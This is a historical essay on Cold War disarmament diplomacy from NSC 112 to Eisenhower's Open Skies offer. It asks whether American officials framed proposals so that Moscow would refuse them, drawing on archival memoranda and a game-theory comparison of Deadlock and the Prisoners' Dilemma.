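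Nitze's group thought that until the West had rearmed, an attempt to negotiate a general settlement could be "only a tactic", though a useful one, since it could win public support for rearmament and reduce the immediate risk of war. The group wanted the Western terms to look fair to people in the free world and to include at least effective United Nations control of all armaments. It believed that the Soviet government could not live with such terms unless it changed its whole system, and that everyone would be able to see if the Soviets refused the terms, or accepted them and cheated.

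This reasoning resembles Spanier and Nogee's account of the joker, because the planners hoped to gain from an attractive offer that they were almost sure Moscow would reject. But they did not suggest adding anything to the terms to provoke a refusal. They thought a safe agreement needed United Nations control anyway. A refusal would also have suited them for the time being, since they did not want to settle anything while the West was weak.

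### An offer that would pay either way

In 1950 the United States had no general disarmament plan to offer. Carlton Savage of the Policy Planning Staff explained in *Draft Paper by Mr. Carlton Savage* (March 1951) why the country needed one. Moscow was still promoting Vyshinsky's one-third cut and was gaining propaganda value from it because Washington had no counterproposal. Americans were also uneasy that their government was rearming on a huge scale with no plan for disarming later.

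Savage called the problem almost insoluble and offered only general principles. He proposed that no country's armed forces and police exceed about 1 per cent of its population, with an upper limit of a million men, and that military spending stay below about 5 per cent of national product. The upper limit would apply to any country with more than 100 million people, including both superpowers. First, each country would have to declare its forces and weapons and let others check the figures. Savage recommended that the count include atomic weapons, though he noted that the government still had to decide whether it could agree to that.

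In July 1951 the Secretaries of State and Defense turned such ideas into a policy paper, NSC 112. They proposed that countries disclose and verify all their armaments in phases, as the first step towards reducing them. The State Department's *First Progress Report on NSC 112* (1952) quotes a paragraph in which they said the proposal would benefit the United States if the Soviet Union accepted it and would be "advantageous to the United States for its propaganda value even if ...".

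That sentence is good evidence that officials counted on benefiting from a refusal, but they did not rank refusal against acceptance. Suppose Northland values acceptance of its offer at 10 points and refusal at 3. It gains by making the offer whatever Southland replies. The same is true if acceptance is worth 3 and refusal 10, but only then does Northland have a reason to add a clause that Southland could not accept.

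In January 1952, Secretary of State Dean Acheson reported on NSC 112 that his department would keep the new Disarmament Commission's attention on disclosure and verification, mainly for the reasons in that paragraph. Soviet delegates often complained that the West talked about control for its own advantage, and Acheson's report partly supports them. But one of the two advantages depended on Soviet acceptance. A Soviet Union that had really disclosed its forces and let others check them would have been much less dangerous to the West, even before any disarmament.

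### The launch of November 1951

British officials had meanwhile written a similar plan. In autumn 1951 John Hickerson reported to Acheson, in the memorandum *Regulation of Armed Forces and Armaments*, that the two governments' experts had agreed on a joint outline. He proposed publishing it on about 7 November, when the United States, Britain and France would issue identical statements and Truman would address the country. Hickerson would try to arrange for Acheson to speak in the General Assembly before Vyshinsky. He asked for a quick decision "in order to reap the maximum benefits in the General Assembly".

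The outline attached to this schedule was a serious piece of work. It rejected a single count on a fixed date because a disarmament programme would need up-to-date figures, so disclosure would be continuous. No stage would begin until the parties had satisfactorily completed the one before. The early stages would cover troops, police and reserves, along with their weapons and supplies. Atomic weapons would follow in separate stages. Like Savage, the outline included American bombs, and it declared that the United States was prepared to disclose them in due course.

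They also stated that nobody could carry out a disarmament programme while the fighting in Korea continued, and that progress depended on settling other political disputes. If the Soviets had accepted, negotiations would therefore have begun well before any inspectors arrived. This delay meant that the Americans risked little by making the offer. It also gave Moscow a reason to doubt the offer, since the Soviet Union had already rejected a French plan in 1949 to count forces without reducing them.

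Before Moscow had refused the count, Truman told Americans in the broadcast (Truman Library, 1951) that it was the first essential and that a nation unwilling to carry it out "is not really interested in disarmament".

Moscow replied on 24 November with extensive amendments, which Acheson described in his progress report. It wanted the Assembly to immediately declare an unconditional ban on atomic weapons, and the great powers to cut their forces by a third within a year. It accepted disclosure and inspection in principle but refused to consider any control system until the ban was in place. Vyshinsky argued that no "sober-minded person" could believe that anyone would build or use the bomb after the Assembly had outlawed it.

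Iraq, Pakistan and Syria then persuaded the Assembly's political committee to send the four powers into private talks, where they agreed only on procedure. On 19 December the committee adopted the Western text, slightly amended, by 44 votes to 5. Ten countries abstained, including India, Indonesia and Egypt. Acheson concluded that Moscow would allow only limited inspection of atomic plants, adding that it was not clear "precisely how limited".

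### The propaganda study of January 1952

The Psychological Strategy Board coordinated American propaganda. On 25 January 1952 its staff completed *Effectiveness of the US-UK-French Disarmament Proposal in the United Nations* (1952), the study summarised in the CIA memorandum to General Smith. The staff examined how the November offer had affected opinion in each region and advised on what to do next.

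European newspapers mostly believed that the Americans meant it. Some were relieved that the West had seized the initiative and made Moscow the side that had to say no. Vyshinsky helped the West by telling the Assembly that the proposal had kept him awake laughing, which the staff considered a major blunder. A vocal European minority still thought the offer was propaganda. Some saw no prospect of disarmament at a time of such tension. Others suspected that Americans distrusted Moscow too much to try seriously and were "merely going through the motions". American speakers added to these doubts by dismissing Soviet ideas quickly and harshly, and Acheson left during the debate for a NATO meeting in Rome.

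Opinion in India was more sceptical. Indian papers that questioned American sincerity tended to outnumber those that accepted it, although many writers blamed Moscow for the failure. India had also asked the Assembly to link disarmament to economic development, which the three Western sponsors opposed. The Anglo-American outline had itself suggested that countries could spend the savings from disarmament on fighting poverty and disease, but Washington was unwilling to commit to this at the United Nations. The staff considered this unwillingness a liability in poorer countries.

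Latin American governments other than Argentina's supported the West, though at least one newspaper in the region called economic development a better way to peace than disarmament. Near Eastern governments seemed preoccupied with their own problems, and many abstained. Egypt supported the Soviet position that the bomb should be banned first.

The staff had also hoped that the offer would persuade Soviet leaders that the United States was peaceful, but they found no sign that it had. Soviet propagandists called the plan a mask for aggression and a way to postpone a ban on the bomb forever, and the staff concluded that Soviet distrust was too deep for any proposal to reduce quickly. If Washington had wanted the offer only for its effect on neutrals and allies, the staff would have had no need to ask whether it had reassured Moscow.

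The staff wrote that the Soviet refusal to accept real inspection "can be exploited psychologically", both to win support for the Western plan and to show that the iron curtain had to be relaxed. They thought it most unlikely that the Soviets would admit inspectors in the present atmosphere, but they suggested exploring an agreement on limited inspection before either side had committed itself to disarm. Vyshinsky had recently seemed to accept "continuous" inspection of atomic plants, and some Europeans thought this was more than propaganda. If Moscow refused the smaller request as well, more people would see the iron curtain as the main cause of distrust.

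The staff were thus proposing to ask Moscow for less, which would be odd if they wanted a refusal. But they also proposed to separate inspection from disarmament entirely, and Moscow had called inspection without disarmament spying. They may have wanted to test Vyshinsky's concession or to obtain another refusal, and they presented both as reasons to go ahead.

Their warnings are stronger evidence than the word "exploited" that they were not hoping for early Soviet agreement. They warned that tempting Soviet counter-offers might weaken European support for rearmament, and that the public might begin to expect real disarmament soon. Such expectations, they wrote, would create a commitment that "could not be fulfilled without jeopardizing our security". They therefore wanted officials to present disarmament as a long-range effort that depended on settling other disputes first.

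The staff had not drafted the November terms, though, and were writing a preliminary assessment for the board's information. They also gave sensible advice that a sincere government would have followed. To counter the suspicion that the proposal was insincere, the United States should keep making it, patiently and without abuse, until people could see that it was settled policy.

### Advice to stop negotiating

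By the middle of 1954, two influential groups had advised against continuing to make offers that the Soviet Union refused. If refused offers were useful, American officials should have wanted to keep making them.

In 1952 Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA. In a letter to Dulles that accompanied the minutes of the panel's June meeting, released by the CIA (1952), the writer cautioned that the minutes might give "a somewhat more definite picture" than was accurate, because he had found that defining the positions sharply made the discussion clearer.

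The panel discussed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test, in the hope of agreeing with Moscow not to test such weapons, but the United States went ahead in November 1952. According to the blogger johnw, in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, the panel's final report went to Acheson in January 1953, and he passed it to his successor, John Foster Dulles. The panel wanted the government to be much more candid with the public about the arms race, and to disengage from the disarmament discussions at the United Nations. In 1946 Oppenheimer had favoured making an offer even though he expected a refusal, but his panel no longer saw enough reason to stay in the talks.

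The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave similar advice for very different reasons in *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc*, sent to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson on 23 June 1954. They argued that any disarmament agreement Moscow would sign was bound to harm American security. They expected the Soviet Union to violate it, and thought the iron curtain "would make a mockery of any inspection system". They therefore advised the United States to stop negotiating on disarmament, atomic energy and every other world issue, to announce this publicly and repeatedly, and to resume only when Moscow had shown a basic change of attitude. The acts they thought might prove such a change included freeing the satellite countries, withdrawing Soviet forces to the borders of the USSR and concluding fair peace treaties with Germany and Austria.

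The Chiefs' position is close to Deadlock, but they believed that Soviet restraint was unobtainable, so any treaty would restrain only the United States. They did not say that they would dislike restraint by both sides. They also feared that once talks began, Washington would come under pressure to make concessions just to show progress, because America's allies were increasingly frightened of Soviet atomic weapons. The Chiefs were not confident that Washington could keep control of the negotiations, as a government needs to be if it makes offers for show.

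Eisenhower's administration kept negotiating. A 1954 policy paper, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, acknowledged serious doubts about whether any safe system was possible in the foreseeable future, but directed the government to "continue to explore fully" a limitation of armaments with Moscow. The Defense Department had to help design a plan as part of a review of NSC 112 then under way, although the Joint Chiefs did not want anyone to offer such a plan and had asked that their views shape the department's part in the review.

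### The meeting of 4 January 1955

The Defense Department submitted its paper on 11 December 1954. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* lists a communication from Wilson to Dulles under that date, so Wilson apparently sent it himself. Three weeks later the two men met with Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and their advisers to discuss the paper. The five-power subcommittee was due to resume its talks in London, and they had to decide what to recommend to the National Security Council. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* describes the meeting in detail.

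Robert Bowie, who had succeeded Nitze as head of policy planning, began with what he saw as the basic issue in the Defense paper, the department's position that no form of disarmament would serve U.S. security interests for the foreseeable future.

Wilson's deputy, Robert Anderson, argued more gently that the United States would probably keep a disarmament agreement more faithfully than the Soviet Union, so it should not accept a control system that Moscow could evade. He added that American factories could now switch quickly to making weapons, an advantage the country would lose if it disarmed. He thought a totalitarian state could return to making weapons more easily.

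General Herbert Loper then explained why the department expected a refusal. Effective disarmament required control so extensive that Soviet leaders could accept it only if they had radically changed their attitude to the rest of the world. There were easier ways to test for that change, such as a treaty on Austria or an agreement to unify Germany. Loper also wanted to drop the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, because nobody could account for all the bomb material already made and so no plan could guarantee that every weapon was gone.

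Wilson doubted that any disarmament agreement would work until the causes of war were removed. He thought partial agreements invited cheating, and the experience of Korea had made him very suspicious of communist promises.

Strauss called his own agency's plan a middle course. Under it, the United States would make no nuclear reductions until both sides had disclosed extensive information about all their forces and inspectors had confirmed it. Moscow would thus face the hardest tests of its intentions first. Strauss noted that if the Soviet Union refused, it would bear the blame for the lack of progress. Loper found the plan acceptable apart from some details.

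Dulles doubted that the United States could agree on disarmament with a powerful country it did not trust, but he thought it had to keep trying. He believed that if it declared the problem insoluble, the world would conclude that it wanted to preserve its nuclear superiority or even start a war. David Wainhouse, a State Department official, added that the communists would otherwise gain the propaganda advantage. Dulles agreed, but warned that the wish for propaganda should not draw the government away from "a realistic and conservative attitude".

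Bowie suggested testing inspection on something smaller than general disarmament, perhaps a halt in the production of nuclear material. Dulles was inclined to agree with Loper that Moscow would find it easier to settle other questions first. Strauss disagreed with both men. He thought Soviet leaders were psychologically committed to their positions on Germany and similar issues, and that the right pressure might get concessions on armaments.

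Then Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic energy and later Nixon's chief arms negotiator, spoke on behalf of the officials who would have to write the detailed plan. He asked whether the committee supported the idea in Loper's paper that the plan should be designed to be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union".

Wilson said he "would not buy such an approach" and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Dulles assumed that everyone sincerely wanted to find an effective plan, and said that if he was wrong, the question would have to go to the President. Strauss, Wilson and Loper agreed that the plan should be an honest effort. Loper explained that his paper reflected the military services' belief that no disarmament plan would serve American interests without a basic change in Soviet intentions, but he said this did not mean the government should produce something "insincere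 and unfair".

### How far to believe the disavowals

Smith had described engineered refusal almost exactly, and the officials responsible for policy rejected it in a top secret meeting, with no foreign or domestic audience. Wilson's answer is especially significant because the paper came from his own department and he had already shown how little he trusted Moscow. The exchange is strong evidence against the claim that the American government had an agreed practice of writing terms to be refused. If it had, Smith would not have needed to ask, and Dulles would have had no reason to treat the idea as something only the President could settle.

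But Loper did not say that Smith had misread his paper. Someone in the Defense Department had apparently proposed an unacceptable plan, or come close enough for a careful official to think so. The reply was also the only one a cabinet officer could comfortably give in front of a note-taker from another department, since nobody who heard the question could have expected the answer to stay private. Smith wrote his own memorandum of the meeting the next day.

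The Defense Department had agreed to seek an honest plan, but within weeks it submitted one that was about as unlikely to succeed as any it could have written. Its new paper of 25 January, summarised in the record of the National Security Council (1955), called for the major powers to agree on one comprehensive plan as a first task. An international body would own and control all atomic material and facilities, and the agreement would specify punishments for violators. Moscow had been refusing international ownership since 1946, and punishment had been the most disputed part of Baruch's plan.

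This need not have been bad faith. International ownership was already the policy of the United States and of a large majority in the United Nations. Loper reasoned that only terms requiring a transformed Soviet Union would be safe. If so, an officer trying to protect the country would have drafted much the same text as one trying to provoke a refusal. One could tell them apart by how they responded to a smaller measure that Moscow might accept and that could be checked on its own.

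Bowie's proposed halt in production of nuclear material was such a measure, and officials discussed it again on 9 February. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, February 9, 1955*, Strauss objected that the Soviet Union might agree to it and so hamper American bomb production without limiting its own military strength in any other way. He also feared that the new American uranium-mining industry would never recover from a shutdown. Loper explained that his department had put inspection of nuclear plants in a later stage because it was sensitive, and that inspecting them earlier would endanger American security. Both would rather propose a broad plan that Moscow was likely to refuse than a narrow one that it might accept. Their reasons were military, and neither mentioned propaganda. Bowie replied that any disarmament programme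 would require the United States to stop production at some point, so Strauss's concern about recovering from a shutdown applied to existing American policy too.

Anderson was uneasy about his department's paper. He said he would have put more emphasis on exploring whether a successful proposal was possible. Five weeks earlier, Dulles had assumed everyone agreed that the government favoured disarmament. Now he listed whether it stood by that position as the first of several issues still needing an answer. He thought it had to, because Eisenhower had said so publicly.

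Eisenhower gave his own view at the National Security Council the next day. He had previously been willing to abolish nuclear weapons even without cuts in armies, because American industry would then be safe from attack and could win a long war. He said he would still accept such a bargain "right this minute" if anyone could show him a foolproof system, but he was now convinced that none existed. He compared disarmament to the fate of Carthage, which surrendered its weapons to Rome on false promises and was attacked at once.

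The Council nevertheless decided that in London the United States would continue to support the existing United Nations plan, adjusted for existing stockpiles, and would avoid commitments that might block later proposals. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, expected the meeting to be largely "a cold war exercise" and was content that the delegation would not have to reveal its intentions. But he saw the talks as a chance to find out what Moscow had meant by its September 1954 proposal, which many people took as a concession on inspection.

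The January disavowals show what the leading officials would not knowingly do, but they had little effect on what the government offered. In February 1955 it still publicly proposed a ban on atomic weapons, which the President no longer thought anyone could enforce. The government had no agreed alternative and was relying on Soviet refusal to give it time to find one. The Council responded by recommending a full-time adviser to rethink the whole policy, and the job went to Harold Stassen.

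Stassen's review did not remove the doubt about sincerity. In December he told Dulles that his group now believed substantial disarmament would be against American interests. In *Memorandum of a Conversation*, Dulles (1955) recorded replying that if that was really the position, the government would soon have to stop "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" and making excuses to avoid the issue.

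On 15 May 1955 the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty, one of the signs of good faith that Loper and the Joint Chiefs had named. Five days earlier it had accepted much of the Western position on the size of armies. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs responded in memoranda that June.

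## The Soviet concessions of May 1955 and the American response

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of the Western disarmament plan, so Washington's reaction can serve as the Cold War's first test of whether the United States wanted such proposals accepted. According to Clemens and Griffiths, Moscow adopted the Western ceilings for armies, the timetable that Britain and France had suggested for abolishing nuclear weapons, and a single control body in place of two. It also proposed an end to nuclear tests and offered control posts to give warning of a surprise attack. But it conceded almost nothing on the inspection of disarmament itself, keeping its earlier terms on when inspectors would arrive and what they could see. Moscow also wanted all foreign bases closed by the end of 1957, and it left the punishment of violations to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

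Moscow admitted in the proposal that a government could make atomic bombs in secret despite any inspection, and that an agreement claiming to prevent this "would create a false sense of security". The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Western governments had been warning of hidden bombs for years. But Moscow was still asking for complete nuclear disarmament, though by its own account nobody could check it. It suggested that the powers first settle their main political disputes and use the control posts to build trust.

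The American position also had a gap, because the United States had not approved the Anglo-French compromise on the timing of nuclear disarmament and was waiting for Moscow's reaction. Under that compromise, countries would start giving up nuclear weapons once they had made three-quarters of their cuts in conventional forces. When Moscow accepted this timing, it agreed to something that the most important Western government had not yet offered.

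### From the first replies to the council of 30 June

The first Western replies were warm. The French delegate, Jules Moch, called the proposal historic and said it looked "too good to be true". On 12 May James Wadsworth of the United States told the five-power subcommittee that he was "gratified" to see Moscow accept so many Western ideas. Six days later the Western majority adjourned the talks over Soviet protests. The West had just invited Moscow to a summit, which might change everything under discussion, but the Soviet delegates wanted to prepare an agreement for the leaders to sign.

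The Western delegates adjourned and so put off asking what a control post would be. Seventeen months later, the journalist William Frye was still complaining in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) that Moscow had never made clear whether the inspectors could move around or what instruments they would have.

Before the summit, according to the North Atlantic Council (1955), the three Western powers called the Soviet proposals an advance but questioned their sincerity. The full text soon appeared in New York as a twelve-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955). Its cover carried the phrase "strict international control and inspection", but the terms inside were weaker than that.

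The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) summarizes the first report Harold Stassen presented to the council, on 26 May. Stassen wanted the United States to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons and instead propose that both sides stop expanding their means of delivering them, with inspectors watching for a surprise attack. Each country would announce its flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, so an unannounced movement would be a sign of hostile intentions. The arrangement would at first bind only the United States and the Soviet Union, for perhaps five or ten years. Vice President Nixon pointed out that it would eventually have to include communist China. Stassen replied that this could wait, because the United States would keep its "great nuclear capability" and need not worry if Moscow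 smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

Sixteen days after Moscow accepted a Western timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons, the president's disarmament adviser recommended giving up abolition. Eisenhower broadly agreed. He wanted inspectors to be free to set up radar stations anywhere in any country, and he was worried about leaks. If the Russians learned what the Americans were assuming, he said, they would treat it as their minimum and press for concessions "we could not envisage". The administration was preparing for a negotiation it took seriously, but it no longer had in mind the agreement under discussion in the subcommittee.

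Eisenhower wanted the departments' opinions by 1 July. Stassen's staff met the CIA and the State Department on 3 June, the Joint Chiefs on 6 June and the Atomic Energy Commission on 15 June. The Joint Chiefs sent Defense Secretary Wilson their comments on 16 June, and Wilson sent Eisenhower a memorandum on 28 June. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* includes a handwritten note that Eisenhower heard the memorandum's contents on 29 June. Dulles was by then drafting his own paper, and the council met on 30 June to discuss the whole question.

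In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that Washington did not want an agreement, and these papers are his main evidence. In 1982 Reagan administration officials refused to release much of Wilson's memorandum, including the passages Evangelista later quoted, and he obtained the full text only in July 1989. Part of what Eisenhower said on 30 June was still secret when the article appeared.

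McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, also reports that Stassen's plan met strong resistance, citing Wilson's memorandum and Dulles's draft. By July American officials were concentrating on inspection. They hoped the summit would instruct the United Nations to do the same, but dropped the idea when the Soviets objected.

### Geneva and the September reservation

At the Geneva summit in July, Bulganin offered a less demanding version of the May proposal. He dropped the demand to close foreign bases, the two-year timetable and the passage on hidden weapons. But he added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the forces of smaller countries, which would have prevented West Germany from raising the army of 500,000 that NATO was planning. Western leaders' only response to the plan was to object that fixed posts were not enough to guard against a surprise attack. Each of them proposed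 his own scheme for inspection or control. Eisenhower presented his, Open Skies, on 21 July. Under it, the two superpowers would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles told the council a week later that the Soviets had wanted the leaders' joint instructions to their foreign ministers to mention a ban on the bomb. The British and French had felt unable to oppose this, but the American delegation kept the mention out "without public notice". Dulles thought that fortunate, because it would have been awkward for the United States to be the only one of the four powers against it. He hoped to prepare public opinion so that nobody could cite American opposition to a ban as proof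 that the country opposed disarmament.

On 25 August Stassen warned the Soviet chargé d'affaires that the United States would treat its earlier disarmament positions as "reserved and inactive", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955*. It would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them, because many required new study in the light of its inspection programme. On 6 September he announced this "reservation" in the subcommittee. It covered everything the United States had proposed before the summit, including the ceilings on armies that Moscow had accepted in May.

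The American retreat after the Soviet concessions is more suspicious if the reasons for it predate the concessions. In January, General Loper had wanted to drop the goal of banning nuclear weapons, and in February Eisenhower had told the council that he no longer believed anyone could enforce such a ban. The concessions therefore exposed a change of mind that the government had not made public.

The ceilings for armies are a worse case. Frye wrote that in 1952 the United States had confidently proposed a limit of 1 to 1.5 million men, "knowing—or thinking that we knew—the Communists never would agree". It could claim to support disarmament without any danger of having to disarm. When Moscow did agree, "we gulped and took another look at the deal". As Nogee also saw, the trouble was that so small a force could not staff the overseas bases, and the powers had not yet settled the future of Germany.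 Frye cited no documents for his claim about 1952, but he was a well-informed reporter at the United Nations, and American behaviour in 1955 was what one would expect if he was right.

Moscow had not accepted the inspection that the West had always made a condition of reductions. This would have justified the Americans in withholding their signature, but it does not explain why they also shelved the numerical ceilings, which they could have kept on offer while arguing only about inspection. Henry Cabot Lodge, at the United Nations, seems to have seen this. In a letter to Stassen, he urged that the government authorise him to lift the reservation, particularly on cuts in conventional forces.

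### Deadlock and the Prisoners' Dilemma

Evangelista wrote his article to test theories of how rivals learn to cooperate. According to one, a government should use Tit-for-Tat, starting by cooperating and then copying its rival's last move. According to another, known as GRIT, it should make a series of small unilateral concessions to overcome the rival's mistrust. If the two superpowers were close to agreement in May 1955, as Evangelista believes, the Soviet concessions should have worked.

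Tit-for-Tat is a remedy for the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to exploit the other. Evangelista argues that the superpowers were playing Deadlock instead. The two games differ only in how a player ranks the two middle outcomes, shown here from the American point of view, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoners' Dilemma | Deadlock |
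|---|---|---|
| The United States arms and the Soviet Union does not | 4 | 4 |
| Neither arms | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| The Soviet Union arms and the United States does not | 1 | 1 |

In a single round of either game, the United States does better by arming, whatever Moscow does. The games differ when they are repeated for years and Moscow plays Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the numbers are points that add up over ten rounds. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the United States gets 3 points a round if it shows restraint, for a total of 30. If it arms throughout, it gets 4 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of only 22. In Deadlock, restraint brings 20 points, while arming brings 4 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 31. A Soviet concession cannot make restraint the better choice in Deadlock, because if Moscow disarms first, the United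 States gains a point by continuing to arm.

One side's preferences are enough to produce this result, so the Soviet Union may have wanted mutual restraint in 1955 and still have had no way to get it. Evangelista attributes the American preference to pressure for arming inside the government, which Tit-for-Tat leaves out because it treats each country as a single player. For the same reason, he doubts explanations that blame the failure on mistrust by individual leaders such as Dulles.

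But an official who wanted mutual restraint could also have turned down the Soviet offer. Suppose he has the preferences of the Prisoners' Dilemma but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that Moscow will keep an agreement that nobody can check properly. The agreement is worth 3 points to him if Moscow keeps it and 1 point if Moscow cheats. That averages 1.8 points, less than the 2 points from an arms race, so he refuses. Better inspection might deter cheating and raise the chance to 80 per cent. The agreement would then be worth 2.6 points, and he would accept. An official with Deadlock preferences would refuse even if he were certain that Moscow would comply, because mutual restraint is worth only 2 points to him and an arms race 3.

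Showing that Washington was in Deadlock therefore requires finding officials who would have rejected an agreement even if they could verify it perfectly. Many of the objections American officials raised in 1955 were about verification. Frye explained that a country could launch its aircraft and missiles first and mobilise its army afterward, so inspectors at railway junctions would see nothing until the bombs had fallen. At Geneva, Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that either country could hide five hundred atomic bombs where no inspector would find them. He told Khrushchev that inspecting ports and airports would take too many people. Khrushchev answered that the posts were meant to reveal armies moving forward, and Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare.

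The objection that control posts could not find hidden weapons was correct, but Moscow had not offered the posts for that purpose. Neither side knew how to find hidden bombs, which was a reason to give up a complete nuclear ban, as Stassen had recommended. But armies are much harder to hide than bombs, so the problem did not justify refusing a ceiling on them.

Evangelista's argument is strong on armies. The American objections to a limit of 1.5 million men would have applied even if inspectors had verified every Soviet troop cut. The United States wanted its overseas bases, and the Army, according to Frye, insisted on keeping its existing strength to fight small wars that air power did not deter. The government did prefer an arms race to mutual restraint at the troop level it had proposed. On nuclear weapons, distrust and the lack of any workable inspection would have produced the same refusal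 even without Deadlock. But Eisenhower's government appeared to want an agreement on inspection itself a great deal.

### Where Open Skies came from

The idea of Open Skies came from a group whose task was psychological warfare. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, gathered eleven specialists at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, with the economist Walt Rostow as chairman. They met for six days, ending on 10 June 1955, to look for "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities" before the summit. According to McDonnell, Eisenhower had asked Rockefeller for an answer to the Soviet proposal of May. The panel suggested an agreement that would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

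Rockefeller called a second panel later in the year, with a different chairman. Its report, *Psychological Aspects of United States Strategy* (1955), advised "continually applying pressure on the Soviet bloc" to expose Soviet insincerity. Eisenhower would have consulted advisers of this sort if he had only been choosing a slogan.

But Eisenhower may have wanted the flights for reasons of his own. His son John, who was with him in Geneva, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that his father had heard such ideas in Washington and put them aside, then sincerely believed at the summit that he had thought of this one himself. Eisenhower checked the plan carefully with Admiral Radford and General Gruenther, NATO's commander in Europe, before he spoke.

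### Would Eisenhower have honoured a yes?

The first reason to doubt Eisenhower's sincerity is that the United States had little to lose. At breakfast with the British on 20 July, he remarked that the Russians already knew where the American installations were. Frye thought that anyone could photograph 99 per cent of the United States by hiring a private plane. The flights would have given the Americans targeting information they lacked, and Frye suspected that Soviet leaders also feared what pictures of their labour camps would do to their reputation. The Americans would benefit even if Moscow refused, because it would look as though it had something to hide.

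Eisenhower also kept the offer secret until he made it. At lunch on 20 July he asked Zhukov whether inspection of large installations such as airfields and missile factories would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said it would be, and agreed in principle. Eisenhower did not mention flights. McDonnell suspects that he was trying to get the Soviets to reject something they had first favoured, but admits that Eisenhower never explained himself. But he may simply not have wanted to reveal Open Skies over lunch, since an account of that day in the State Department records suggests that he had not yet decided whether to raise it in his opening remarks or later in the conference.

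Even if the Soviets refused, the United States could still get aerial photographs. Allen Dulles said in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that the U-2 spy plane was already under development when Eisenhower spoke, and that the CIA pushed it forward after Moscow said no. Its first operational flight over the Soviet Union came about a year after the summit. The U-2 made a Soviet refusal easier to bear but did not make it preferable, because the flights were illegal and the Soviets would eventually shoot one down.

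The best evidence of Eisenhower's sincerity is how he responded when he had something to give up. After Eisenhower's speech, Khrushchev told him that the plan was impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower replied that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets took his. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev said nothing and "ran out". The next day Khrushchev told a group that conferences always had people who made proposals they knew others would turn down, just for propaganda advantage. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

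This is Eisenhower's own account of the conversation, and he could have made the offer safely if he was sure the Soviets would refuse. But he took the same position with his advisers, telling them to keep pushing Open Skies even if it meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals. In October the American government formally offered to accept ground control teams as well as the flights, according to an official chronology in the archive of the human rights organisation ICAAD. A government that wanted its plan refused would be unlikely to add the inspection method the Soviets favoured.

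His advisers were also preparing for acceptance. Stassen had a group working out the details within a week, and on 30 August the United States submitted an outline plan. John Foster Dulles urged the council not to handle the offer like "a propaganda stunt" and, if the Soviets did not accept, to wait at least a month before criticising them. Senator Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping bombs during their reconnaissance flights, but Dulles said the flights might need relatively few planes. Wilson, whose department had resisted Stassen's plan in June, called Open Skies a practical beginning of inspection.

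Publicity may have been part of the American effort to win Soviet agreement. In an August letter to Stassen, which the State Department recorded, Lodge predicted that the pressure of world opinion would bring agreement if the Americans applied it skilfully. They had some reason to think so, because Moscow had attacked Eisenhower's plan for an international atomic agency in 1953 but had decided to join by July 1955.

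Popular accounts quote Eisenhower as saying later that he had known the Soviets would never accept Open Skies, and had thought a refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control. If he said it, the remark would count against all this evidence and settle at least part of the question. But the quotation circulates without a date or an interviewer's name. It may come from Philip Crowl's 1964 interview with him for Princeton University's oral history of John Foster Dulles. The Eisenhower Library lists Open Skies among the interview's subjects, but this does not establish that he made the remark there. Without a firm source, the quotation deserves little weight.

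Even if Eisenhower did say it, he was speaking long after the refusal and may have remembered being surer than he was. John Eisenhower thought the chances of acceptance had been doubtful, but said that his father was "quite prepared to go through with it" and was greatly disappointed by the refusal. A son's recollection three decades later is not strong evidence either. The two statements are compatible, though. If both are accurate, Eisenhower expected the Soviets to refuse and could make some use of their refusal, but would have honoured the offer if they had accepted.

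### What the historians disagree about

Rostow chaired the Quantico panel, so his account of it in *Open Skies* (1982) has authority but also an obvious interest. The panel hoped to test how serious Moscow was about disarmament, and such a test is useful whatever the result. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), places Open Skies among Eisenhower's psychological warfare campaigns. Ira Chernus is similarly sceptical about 1953, when, he writes in *Candor And Korea*, the administration "had decided not to make any serious initiatives on disarmament". Helen Bury, in *Eisenhower and the Cold War Arms Race* (2014), treats Open Skies as a real attempt to slow the arms race and blames military and industrial interests for obstructing it.

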